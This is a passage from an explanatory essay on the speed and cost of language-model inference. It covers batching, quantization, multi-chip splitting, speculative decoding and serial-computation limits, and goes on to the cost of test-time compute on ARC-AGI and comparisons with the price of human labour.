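Going from one user to 25 is well worth it, because the cost falls by a factor of 21 while the wait grows by a fifth. Going from 125 to 250 saves only a quarter of the cost and lengthens the wait by half, though a provider that competes on price will still be tempted to do it.

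Real machines show the same trade-off. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, so each token took about 30 times as much GPU time. Adding users raises total throughput only up to a point. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 GPUs running Kimi K2.6 on 8,000-token prompts reaches that point at about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and more users only slow one another down. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit is about 130 users.

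### Why agents take longer still

An agent goes through both stages many times. It reasons, issues a command such as "run the tests", and stops until the tool finishes. Then it reads the result and reasons again. The rounds can't overlap if each command depends on the previous result.

Suppose a job takes 50 rounds. In each round, the model spends 1 second reading and 5 seconds writing 300 tokens, and a tool runs for 4 seconds. The job takes 500 seconds. If a faster chip let the model write ten times as quickly, each round would still take 5.5 seconds and the job would take 275 seconds, so it would finish less than twice as fast.

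In practice, a whole job takes much longer than a single answer. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* page for November 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort takes 245 seconds to produce the first token of an answer and 41.8 minutes to complete a test task, excluding tool time. At low effort, it takes 7 seconds and 5.5 minutes.

### Reading fewer bytes

Engineers can raise the memory limit by increasing memory bandwidth or by reducing the number of bytes read per token. Quantization reduces the bytes by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the model in the example reads 20 gigabytes per token, and its ceiling rises from 200 tokens a second to 400. Half a byte can represent only 16 different values, so rounding errors can make the model's answers worse. Developers usually quantize only the parts of the model where it does little harm, and some train the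 model further with the less precise numbers so that it adapts to them.

Sparse models reduce the data read per token even more. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters belong to many small sub-networks, or "experts", and the model sends each token through only a few of them. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. At half a byte each they fill 372 gigabytes, but Shan and colleagues calculate that the model reads only about 21 gigabytes per token.

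This speed advantage shrinks as more people use a sparse model at once, because different users' tokens need different experts. Erdil (2025) gives the calculation in *Inference economics of language models*. If the model uses one expert in 16 for each token and picks them at random, a batch of *b* users needs a fraction 1 − (15/16)ᵇ of the experts. That is 6% for one user, 64% for 16 users and 98% for 64. A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step, although it still saves on arithmetic.

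### Splitting a model over several chips

A provider can raise the bandwidth by spreading the model over several chips, each of which reads only its own share. Eight chips with 8 terabytes per second each have 64 together. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the network before any of them can go on. These exchanges take longer as more chips join in. In Erdil's simplest version,

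time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes read / (chips × bandwidth of one chip)

The formula gives the following results for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and 140 gigabytes of weights, on H100 chips with 3.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
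|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 104 | 5.9 ms | 0.4 ms | 159 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips. A provider that spent four times as much on chips would get a slower model. At 26 chips, communication between chips takes more time than reading memory, so the other remedies also help less. Halving the bytes per parameter would double the speed on one chip, but by Erdil's approximation it raises the top speed of a large model on many chips by only about a quarter.

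The same approximation implies that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. This supports premise 1, since a more capable model of the same design is usually larger. But a model 100 times the size is only about ten times slower.

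Actual machines fall well short of the memory limit. For GLM-5 on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, 64 terabytes per second divided by 21 gigabytes per token gives a ceiling of about 3,047 tokens a second, or half that with weights at one byte each. The fastest one-byte results that Shan and colleagues list for ordinary software are 114 and 136 tokens a second, depending on the length of the prompt. Ordinary software runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, and the chip loses time starting and stopping each one. This lost time hardly matters when a token takes 20 milliseconds, but it matters a great deal when a token takes one millisecond. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, which alone would limit a model to 200 steps a second.

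Better software can recover a good part of this loss. TileRT compiles the entire model into one kernel that stays on the chip and fetches the next weights while it calculates with the current ones. It reached 340 and 494 tokens a second in the same two tests, about three times the speed of ordinary software. Part of it has to be rewritten for each new model design, and in August 2026 it supported only a few. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) reports 580 tokens a second from a different program, on a model that has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. That program removes needless copying, merges kernels, and runs GPU and CPU work at the same time.

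### Getting several tokens from one reading

A model can check proposed tokens faster than it can write them. Given the next five tokens, it can process all five at once, as it does with a prompt, and the chip reads the weights only once. Speculative decoding exploits this. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own. Erdil describes the rule for rejecting tokens, which ensures that the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything itself, so speculative decoding doesn't reduce quality.

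The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a proposed token. Suppose the draft has *k* tokens and each has the same chance *a* of acceptance. The first position always yields a token, because the large model replaces a rejected one. The second yields a token only if the first passed, the third only if the first two passed, and so on. The expected yield is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − *a*ᵏ) / (1 − *a*)

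In the running example, the large model takes 5 milliseconds per reading. If the draft model takes half a millisecond per token and proposes five tokens, a full cycle takes 7.5 milliseconds.

| Chance of acceptance | Tokens per cycle | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No draft model | 1 | 200 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 258 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 370 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 448 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 546 |

Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% within Meta's Llama family. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because each cycle also takes longer. At 80% acceptance, drafting ten tokens instead of five raises the yield to 4.5 tokens, but the cycle takes 10 milliseconds, so the speed barely changes. Speculative decoding also relies on idle arithmetic units. On a busy server, checking wrong guesses takes computing time away from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple the output of the decoding stage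 but multiply a server's total output by only 1.6 to 2, since they don't speed up prefill.

In multi-token prediction, the large model produces the guesses itself. Developers add small extra parts to the network and train them to predict the tokens after the next one, and the model checks these guesses on its following pass. This avoids a separate draft model, whose guesses often differ from what the large model would write. The fastest conventional results that Shan and colleagues list all use multi-token prediction.

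Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise every position together over several passes, rather than writing the tokens in order. If a block of 256 tokens needs 32 passes, the chip produces an average of eight tokens each time it reads the model's weights. Google's DiffusionGemma works in blocks of 256, and *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that it exceeds that speed on a single H100, up to four times as fast as models that write token by token. With 26 billion parameters, it is far smaller than the leading reasoning models.

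### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some companies build chips that hold the weights in fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer. Shan and colleagues report that its CS-3 has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, more than 2,600 times the 8 terabytes per second in the example. The 40-gigabyte model would fit, and the memory limit would rise to 525,000 tokens a second. Memory is no longer the bottleneck, but no such system comes near that speed because moving results through the layers also takes time.

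The drawback of on-chip memory is its limited capacity. A trillion parameters at half a byte each fill 500 gigabytes, or 12 wafers, not counting users' KV caches. A company that buys such chips also has to guess how much of its traffic will need the extra speed. With GPUs, it can switch machines between fast service for a few users and cheap service for many as demand changes. Shan and colleagues think many providers will run fast software on the GPUs they have because of this flexibility, although they expect on-chip memory to stay ahead at the very highest speeds.

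### How fast current models write

The models most people regard as the best are among the slower ones. The figures in the table all come from Artificial Analysis, some directly, including from its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* page, and others through MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) and Build Fast with AI. They date from different months of 2026, so small differences mean little.

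| Model | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 54 | 185 to 222 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 to 69 | 145 to 161 s | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.2 | 141 | 71 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 305 | 33 s | Build Fast with AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 28 s | MEO Advisors |
| Mercury 2 (a diffusion model) | 1,075 | 9 s | MEO Advisors |

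OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models or how many users share a machine, so outsiders can't tell how much of the slowness comes from model size and how much from sharing machines to keep costs down. At least some of the slowness is a choice, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode like Opus 5's.

The number of tokens a model writes can affect response time more than how fast it writes them. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna at low effort as the quickest on its test tasks, at 0.6 minutes each. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 37 minutes and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes 43.7. Five months earlier, Xiaomi had shown how quickly a very large model can write.

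### A trillion parameters at 1,000 tokens a second

On 8 June 2026, the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi and the team behind TileRT released a fast version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), it was the first model with a trillion parameters to generate more than 1,000 tokens a second, and it peaked at about 1,200 in a demonstration. It ran on one standard server with eight GPUs. OraCore's *Xiaomi MiMo pushes 1T model to 1000 tokens/s* gives 50 to 100 tokens a second for the ordinary version and 500 to 1,000 for the fast one.

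Xiaomi combined three of the remedies. It stored the experts, which make up most of the model, at half a byte per parameter and trained the model to work with the compressed experts. It left the other parts at their original precision because reducing precision everywhere tends to harm complex reasoning and coding. In Xiaomi's tests, the compressed model performed about as well as the original.

The second remedy was a form of speculative decoding called DFlash. An ordinary draft model guesses one token at a time, so making it better also makes it slower. DFlash fills in a block of eight tokens in one pass, much as a diffusion model does. It also reads only the most recent text, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. On coding tasks, the large model accepted an average of 6.30 tokens per check, and up to 7.14 in some samples. The Context (2026) gives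 averages of 5.56 for reasoning and 4.29 for agents. Acceptance was lower in open conversation, where the next words are harder to guess.

TileRT was the third. It removed most of the pauses between kernels, and its developers adapted it to the half-byte experts and to DFlash.

At 1,000 tokens a second and 6.3 tokens per check, the large model ran about once every 6.3 milliseconds. That is slower than the 5 milliseconds per reading in the example above, so most of the speed came from accepting about six tokens at a time. If each check took as long on other work, the model would write about 880 tokens a second when reasoning and 680 as an agent, which fits the range OraCore gives.

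Xiaomi charged three times the normal price for about ten times the speed, in a promotion that ran from 9 to 23 June and was open by application only. Xiaomi (2026) reported that more than 3,000 companies and their developers applied within 12 hours of the announcement. The company limited sessions in the free chat version to 30 minutes and closed any that stayed idle for five minutes. The Context was sceptical of the marketing and told readers to separate the reproducible engineering from "demo-grade resource allocation".

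The suspicion has some basis, since Shan and colleagues found that TileRT served only one request at a time on each server, leaving all eight GPUs idle whenever its one user paused. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, a server that writes 1,000 tokens a second without a break produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $6.67 per million. If the user's agent spends two-thirds of its time running tools, the cost triples to $20. That is still below the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2 at ordinary speed. A company could therefore offer such a service at a profit, but only to a few customers per machine.

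Xiaomi published the model's weights and its draft model, and the methods don't depend on anything specific to MiMo. Z.ai already uses TileRT for a fast version of its own GLM-5.1. MiMo is strong evidence against premise 2, because the delay fell about tenfold on ordinary hardware with little or no loss of quality. But at 1,000 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning still take ten seconds.

### Many attempts at once

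Xiaomi also pointed out that a fast model can follow dozens of lines of reasoning in the time that one used to take. Even on a slower model, the memory limit means that parallel attempts add little time, since 16 attempts at one problem can share each reading of the weights just as 16 users can.

Running several attempts in parallel raises the chance of a correct answer but doesn't shorten the wait, because each attempt takes as long as before. If a model solves a problem one time in five and a program can check the answers, 16 independent attempts give a 97% chance that at least one is right. To answer sooner, the model has to divide its reasoning into parts that don't depend on each other's results. This is possible when it checks 30 contracts for the same clause, but not when each step of a proof builds on the one before.

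Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that more parallel computation is not enough for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting changing systems, and that progress on them requires more sequential steps.

Many processors can share the work of adding up a million numbers. One processor working alone has to do 999,999 additions in a row. With half a million processors, each can add one pair, which leaves half a million numbers. The next round leaves a quarter of a million, and after 20 rounds only the total remains. Doubling the list adds one more round.

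Rule 110 is a problem whose steps seem to have to be done one after another. It starts with a row of black and white cells. Eight fixed rules determine each cell's colour in the next row from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The task is to work out the colour of a particular cell in, for example, the millionth row. With a processor for every cell, a computer could work out a whole row at once, but it would still need row 499 before it could start row 500. Some starting patterns may have shortcuts, but a general shortcut is very unlikely. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut could speed up every other program in the same way.

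Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this distinction exact. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class TC contains the problems that a network of simple logic gates can solve with a similarly limited number of gates, arranged in few layers. The number of layers may grow no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, as with the 20 rounds for a million numbers. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to TC and inherently serial if it doesn't. They assume, as most specialists believe, that P contains problems outside TC. The problems in P that are hardest to divide are called P-complete, and a fast parallel method for any one of them would provide fast parallel methods for all of P.

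A language model has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, so a single pass can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however wide the network is. Earlier researchers proved that such a pass stays within TC⁰, the lowest level of the complexity class TC. Writing out the reasoning removes this limit, because each token becomes input for the next pass. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, a result can pass through as many as a million layers in sequence. Generating tokens one after another is therefore slow, but it also enables the model to solve problems that require many sequential steps. In theory, a network could solve them without the extra steps, but it might have to be exponentially wider.

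Liu and colleagues prove that a standard diffusion model remains in the lowest level of TC even with unlimited passes, as long as its output has a fixed size. Their proof assumes the model is trained well with the usual diffusion objective. A model that writes one block after another gains a serial step with each block, but 10,000 tokens in blocks of 256 add only 40 such steps. On inherently serial problems, diffusion may be faster partly because it skips steps the problem needs.

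### How much of real work is serial

The experiments that Liu and colleagues cite fit the hypothesis. On four sets of mathematics problems, Aggarwal and Welleck found that one longer chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. But a user in a hurry might still prefer the vote, because eight chains of 1,000 tokens can run side by side in about an eighth of the time that one chain of 8,000 needs. In another experiment, on training a simulated humanoid to move, an eight-layer network outperformed a four-layer network that was 16 times as wide.

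The theory applies less directly to everyday tasks, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the input grows without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. A weather forecaster, for example, doesn't need the position of every molecule. Liu and colleagues compare school mathematics to a P-complete problem because each quantity depends on earlier ones, but a typical school problem has only a handful of steps. Speculative decoding works for a similar reason, since most tokens in a long chain of reasoning are easy to guess and the large model has to wait for its own result only where a guess fails.

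When a problem does need a long sequence of steps, adding more of today's hardware won't help much. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes strictly sequential computation as close to the worst case for GPUs. Liu and colleagues call for processors that finish each step faster and move data less, and give Cerebras as an example. The hypothesis sets a minimum number of steps for a problem, but not a minimum time per step. A problem that needs 10,000 passes through a model takes 50 seconds at 5 milliseconds per pass and 1 second at 0.1 milliseconds per pass.

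## What does longer thinking buy, and what does it cost?

When a task can wait, extra reasoning usually makes the answer more accurate. In a typical test, each doubling of test-time compute (the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model) adds a similar number of points until the score levels off. But each doubling adds twice as much computation as the one before, so the last few points can take more computation than all the others combined.

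### Why accuracy rises with each doubling

Suppose a model attempts a problem many times and a checker can recognise a correct answer. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the model needs about 7 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. It needs about 69 if one in a hundred succeeds, and 693 if one in a thousand does. If a test contains equal numbers of these three kinds of problem, each tenfold increase in attempts gives the model at least an even chance on another kind. The gains stop when the only problems left are ones the model never solves. Lengthening a single chain of reasoning often produces a similar pattern, because the model has more room to check its steps and abandon a bad approach.

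OpenAI published an early example in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of its first reasoning model, o1. The model took the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students. The costs below assume 10,000 tokens per attempt at o1's original price of $60 per million.

| Attempts per question | Correct answers out of 15 | Cost of the whole contest | Cost of each additional correct answer |
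|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | $9 | $0.81 |
| 64 | 12.5 | $576 | $405 |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | $9,000 | About $6,000 |

With 64 attempts, o1's final answer was the one it reached most often, but with 1,000, a separately trained scoring program helped choose the answer. The extra attempts therefore don't account for all of the gain from 64 to 1,000 attempts.

Recent models show the levelling-off on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that connects them, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a Chinese model scored 84%, 87% and 89% on the first version at low, high and max effort, and 46%, 56% and 61.4% on the harder second version. The model has little left to gain on the first version, but extra thinking still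 helps a good deal on the second.

### When more thinking doesn't help

Reasoning models sometimes waste the extra time, which is called overthinking. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen and colleagues found that such models would solve a trivial sum over and over, using about 20 times as many tokens as an ordinary model. Overthinking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant probabilities. For example, if you have an apple and an orange, and there is a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, how many fruits do you have? Claude models got distracted more often when they reasoned for longer.

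A lower score at higher effort isn't always a sign of overthinking, though. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* put OpenAI's o3-pro at 59.3% on the first ARC test for $4.16 a puzzle, and plain o3 at 60.8% for 50 cents. o3-pro cost eight times as much without scoring higher, but on a test of about a hundred puzzles, a 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. DeepSeek's model shows similar scatter from puzzle to puzzle. Among the first 30 public puzzles in the second ARC test, it solved three at high effort that it failed at max, and three at max that it failed at high.

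Models set to think longer sometimes return no answer. In April 2025, ARC Prize ran o3 and the smaller o4-mini at high effort. Both frequently returned nothing, and the testers left those runs off the leaderboard.

### The $4,560 puzzle

An early version of o3 is the best-known case of expensive thinking. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on the first ARC test, where OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. With 172 times the compute, it reached 87.5%. The figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and cover a set of 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not published or trained on.

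| | Efficient setting | Expensive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts rather than longer ones. The expensive run cost about $453,000 more and solved roughly 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

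These costs are estimates, since OpenAI never sold this version of o3. On launch day, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that 400 public puzzles cost $6,677 in the efficient setting, or about $17 each. The following spring, ARC Prize recalculated using the price of OpenAI's most expensive model, which raised the estimate for the efficient setting to $200 a puzzle and implied about $34,000 a puzzle for the expensive setting. The figures in the table date from December 2025 and use a price of $80 per million tokens.

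Critics called the achievement impractical at any of these prices. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* pointed out that solving a problem once doesn't make it feasible to use the model routinely on similar ones. It also raised the possibility that a system with enough computing power could generate every possible answer and pick the best fit. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the philosopher Toby Ord questioned the efficiency of a model that needed 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

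Chollet denied that the model had reached its score by brute force, because no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 that far. He acknowledged that the model was expensive and that people were cheaper, but he expected its costs to fall "quite dramatically" within months or years.

### What the same scores cost now

He was right about the price. The table gives the later record, with the figures for the second test in December 2025 from ARC Prize. (Poetiq is a company that built a system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers.)

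| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, expensive setting | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | About $12 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-1 | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

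On the first test, the cost of a score in the high eighties fell by a factor of 228,000 in 19 months. A newsletter article, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, called the first year's gain in efficiency "stark". That gain did not come from cheaper tokens. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro. This is twice the price assumed for o3. At that rate, $12 buys about 70,000 tokens, whereas o3 used 57 million.

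The fall in price overstates the general progress in reasoning, because developers had years to prepare for puzzles in this format and because buying 1,024 attempts was an unusually wasteful way to raise a score. But the record shows that the price of a first demonstration is a poor guide to the price two years later.

Small machines can now do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the second test's public leaderboard, using four L4 chips for twelve hours without internet access. If an L4 rents for 80 cents an hour, the entire test cost about $38. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner.

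ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to discover both by trying things, and the score depends on needing no more moves than a typical person. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

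The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, is expensive again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best run in September 2026 scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

### Paying once, in training

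A developer can also improve accuracy by training a model more, which costs money once, instead of having it think longer, which costs money with every question. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained agents of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how far each agent searched ahead before it moved. With ten times the training compute, an agent needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. The trade-off held until the agent was barely searching, since it has to evaluate the position at least once. Jones used boards of at most nine cells by nine, on which search is unusually effective.

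Epoch AI's later estimates cover a wider range of systems, including language models. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that a developer could typically get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. The trade can go further when a program can easily check answers, for example by testing code. In those cases, a million attempts might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Without a checker, extra attempts soon stop helping because the model can't pick out the right answer.

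Snell and colleagues found another limit in 2024. On easy and medium-difficulty mathematics problems, a small language model with extra thinking time could beat one 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, which the small model almost never solved, extra training was a better use of computing power.

The better choice depends on how many questions people will ask. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs 10 cents. At Jones's exchange rate, the developer could instead spend $1 billion on training and pay two-thirds of a cent per answer. For 100 million answers, the first plan costs $110 million and the second just over $1 billion. For 100 billion answers, the first costs $10.1 billion and the second about $1.7 billion. The two plans cost the same at about 10 billion answers. In a 2024 analysis for Epoch AI, Erdil argued more generally that a company able to shift spending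 freely between training and answering should spend roughly equal sums on each.

This weakens the case for specialised systems. The developer of a general model can spread the cost of training across everyone who uses it, whatever the task, and so can afford a lot of training to shorten the model's thinking. The developer of a specialised system with a few thousand users can't justify the same expense, although that system may need less training.

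### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

The price of a given level of ability has also fallen quickly outside puzzle tests. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the price per token of models that reached a given score on six benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark and the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The steepest falls began in 2024, so it was unclear how long they would last.

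However, Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the average length of reasoning models' answers to benchmark questions was growing about fivefold a year. If tokens become 50 times cheaper but an answer uses five times as many, the answer becomes only ten times cheaper. The puzzle costs above already include this effect, because ARC Prize counts the total cost of each puzzle.

The best models have meanwhile become more expensive per token. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1 and $14 for GPT-5.2, and it now charges $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The price of a given level of ability still falls, though someone who always buys the newest flagship may never notice. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) rates the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as equal to GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, only two months after Astra's release.

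### Ord's argument that costs may rise steeply

Ord developed his objection to o3 into a broader argument in a series of essays. Companies usually plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the compute by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy takes ten times as much compute as the last, even though it looks like steady progress. Companies pay for training once, but they pay for test-time compute with every use. If most recent progress has come from longer thinking, the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do.

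Ord later asked whether the same was true of agents. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of the software tasks agents could complete was growing exponentially, and he wanted to know how the cost per hour of work was changing. If an agent does a job twice as long for four times the money, its hourly cost has doubled. From METR's data he found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, and that for some models they were already close to a human wage.

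One reply is that Ord describes what the best performance costs at a given moment, and that this cost soon falls. On the first ARC test, a score in the high eighties cost 900 times as much as paying a person in December 2024, more than twice as much as a person a year later, and less than a hundredth as much as a person by July 2026. If other work follows the same course, a capability will reach a competitive price one to two years after a costly demonstration. Ord's argument would then be mostly about when a capability becomes affordable, and much less about whether it does. The argument matters more if prices start to fall more slowly, which may happen because a company can remove waste like the 1,024 attempts only once.

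A second reply is that more thinking can reduce the total cost. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its third test at six levels of effort.

| Effort | Score, notes only | Cost, notes only | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
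| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the notes-only set-up, the model scored far higher at max effort than with no deliberate reasoning, and cost about half as much. This is likely because a player that has worked out the rules finishes in fewer moves, and each move requires a new request to the model. A little reasoning was worse than none in this set-up, and nobody has explained why.

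Keeping the model's reasoning between moves saved more than any change in effort. With its reasoning kept, Astra used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved in both set-ups and finished about 3.7 times faster across all the runs. OpenAI had reported a similar gain for an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Much of the time and money in the notes-only runs therefore went on repeating reasoning the model had already done.

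These games reward planning more than most tasks do. The saving wouldn't carry over to a single question with a single answer, where max effort just makes the answer slower and more expensive.

### The test of $25 an hour

Current prices can partly test the 2023 forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave AI a 16% chance of costing less than $25 per hour of human work by 2043. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and guessed that a general AI would need about as many, give or take a factor of 10,000. They thought computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by at most a factor of 100 in 15 years. At the lower brain estimate, one AI worker would need 25,000 chips that each perform 4 quadrillion operations a second, which would cost $75,000 an hour at a rent of $3 an hour per chip.

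An existing model costs much less. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 per million for input that OpenAI has stored, and $40 per million for output. I assume that it works as a coding agent with a 140,000-token history, 99% of it stored, as in the typical session that Shan and colleagues measured. I also assume that it writes 500 tokens per round at GPT-6 Astra's speed of about 50 a second.

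| Part of each round | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading stored history | 138,600 | 5.5 cents |
| Reading new text | 1,400 | 1.1 cents |
| Writing reasoning and commands | 500 | 2.0 cents |
| Total | 140,500 | 8.7 cents |

If reading takes 1 second, writing 10 and running a tool 4, the agent completes 240 rounds an hour and costs about $20.80 an hour. That is close to the $19.50 an hour that Artificial Analysis' test tasks imply for the older GPT-6 Astra. Nearly two-thirds of the $20.80 pays for rereading the agent's history, so an agent with a short history would cost much less. The estimate excludes the cost of the computer that runs the tools.

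To compare that with the $25 limit, suppose the agent does two hours of human work per hour of running time, and 70% of its attempts succeed. Each hour of successfully completed work then costs $20.80 / (2 × 0.7), or about $15. If someone who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, that adds about $14, and the total of $29 is over the limit. Checking costs almost as much as the model, and a cheaper model wouldn't reduce the cost of checking.

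For computer work that models already do reliably, the cost condition is met or close to it, 17 years early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 16% looks too low for that kind of work. They could answer that they meant nearly all jobs, and that doing the rest may take vastly more computation than today's models use. A model with 40 billion active parameters writing 50 tokens a second performs about 4 trillion operations a second, 25 million times fewer than their lower figure for the brain. Either such models are still missing most of what a brain does, or the brain is a poor guide to how much computation useful work needs. Other estimates for the brain are much lower. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second, which a single modern chip can supply, was more likely than not to be enough to match it.

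The forecast multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, including the 16% for cost, to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. If the cost condition were certain and the other nine estimates stayed the same, the total would rise only to 2.5%.

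## What happens when the world does not wait for the model?

Puzzles, mathematics contests and coding jobs stay the same while a model works on them, but traffic moves, auction bids come in and opponents act. When the situation changes during the thinking, another second can improve the answer and still make the outcome worse, so a system has to judge how long to think as well as what to do.

### When to stop thinking

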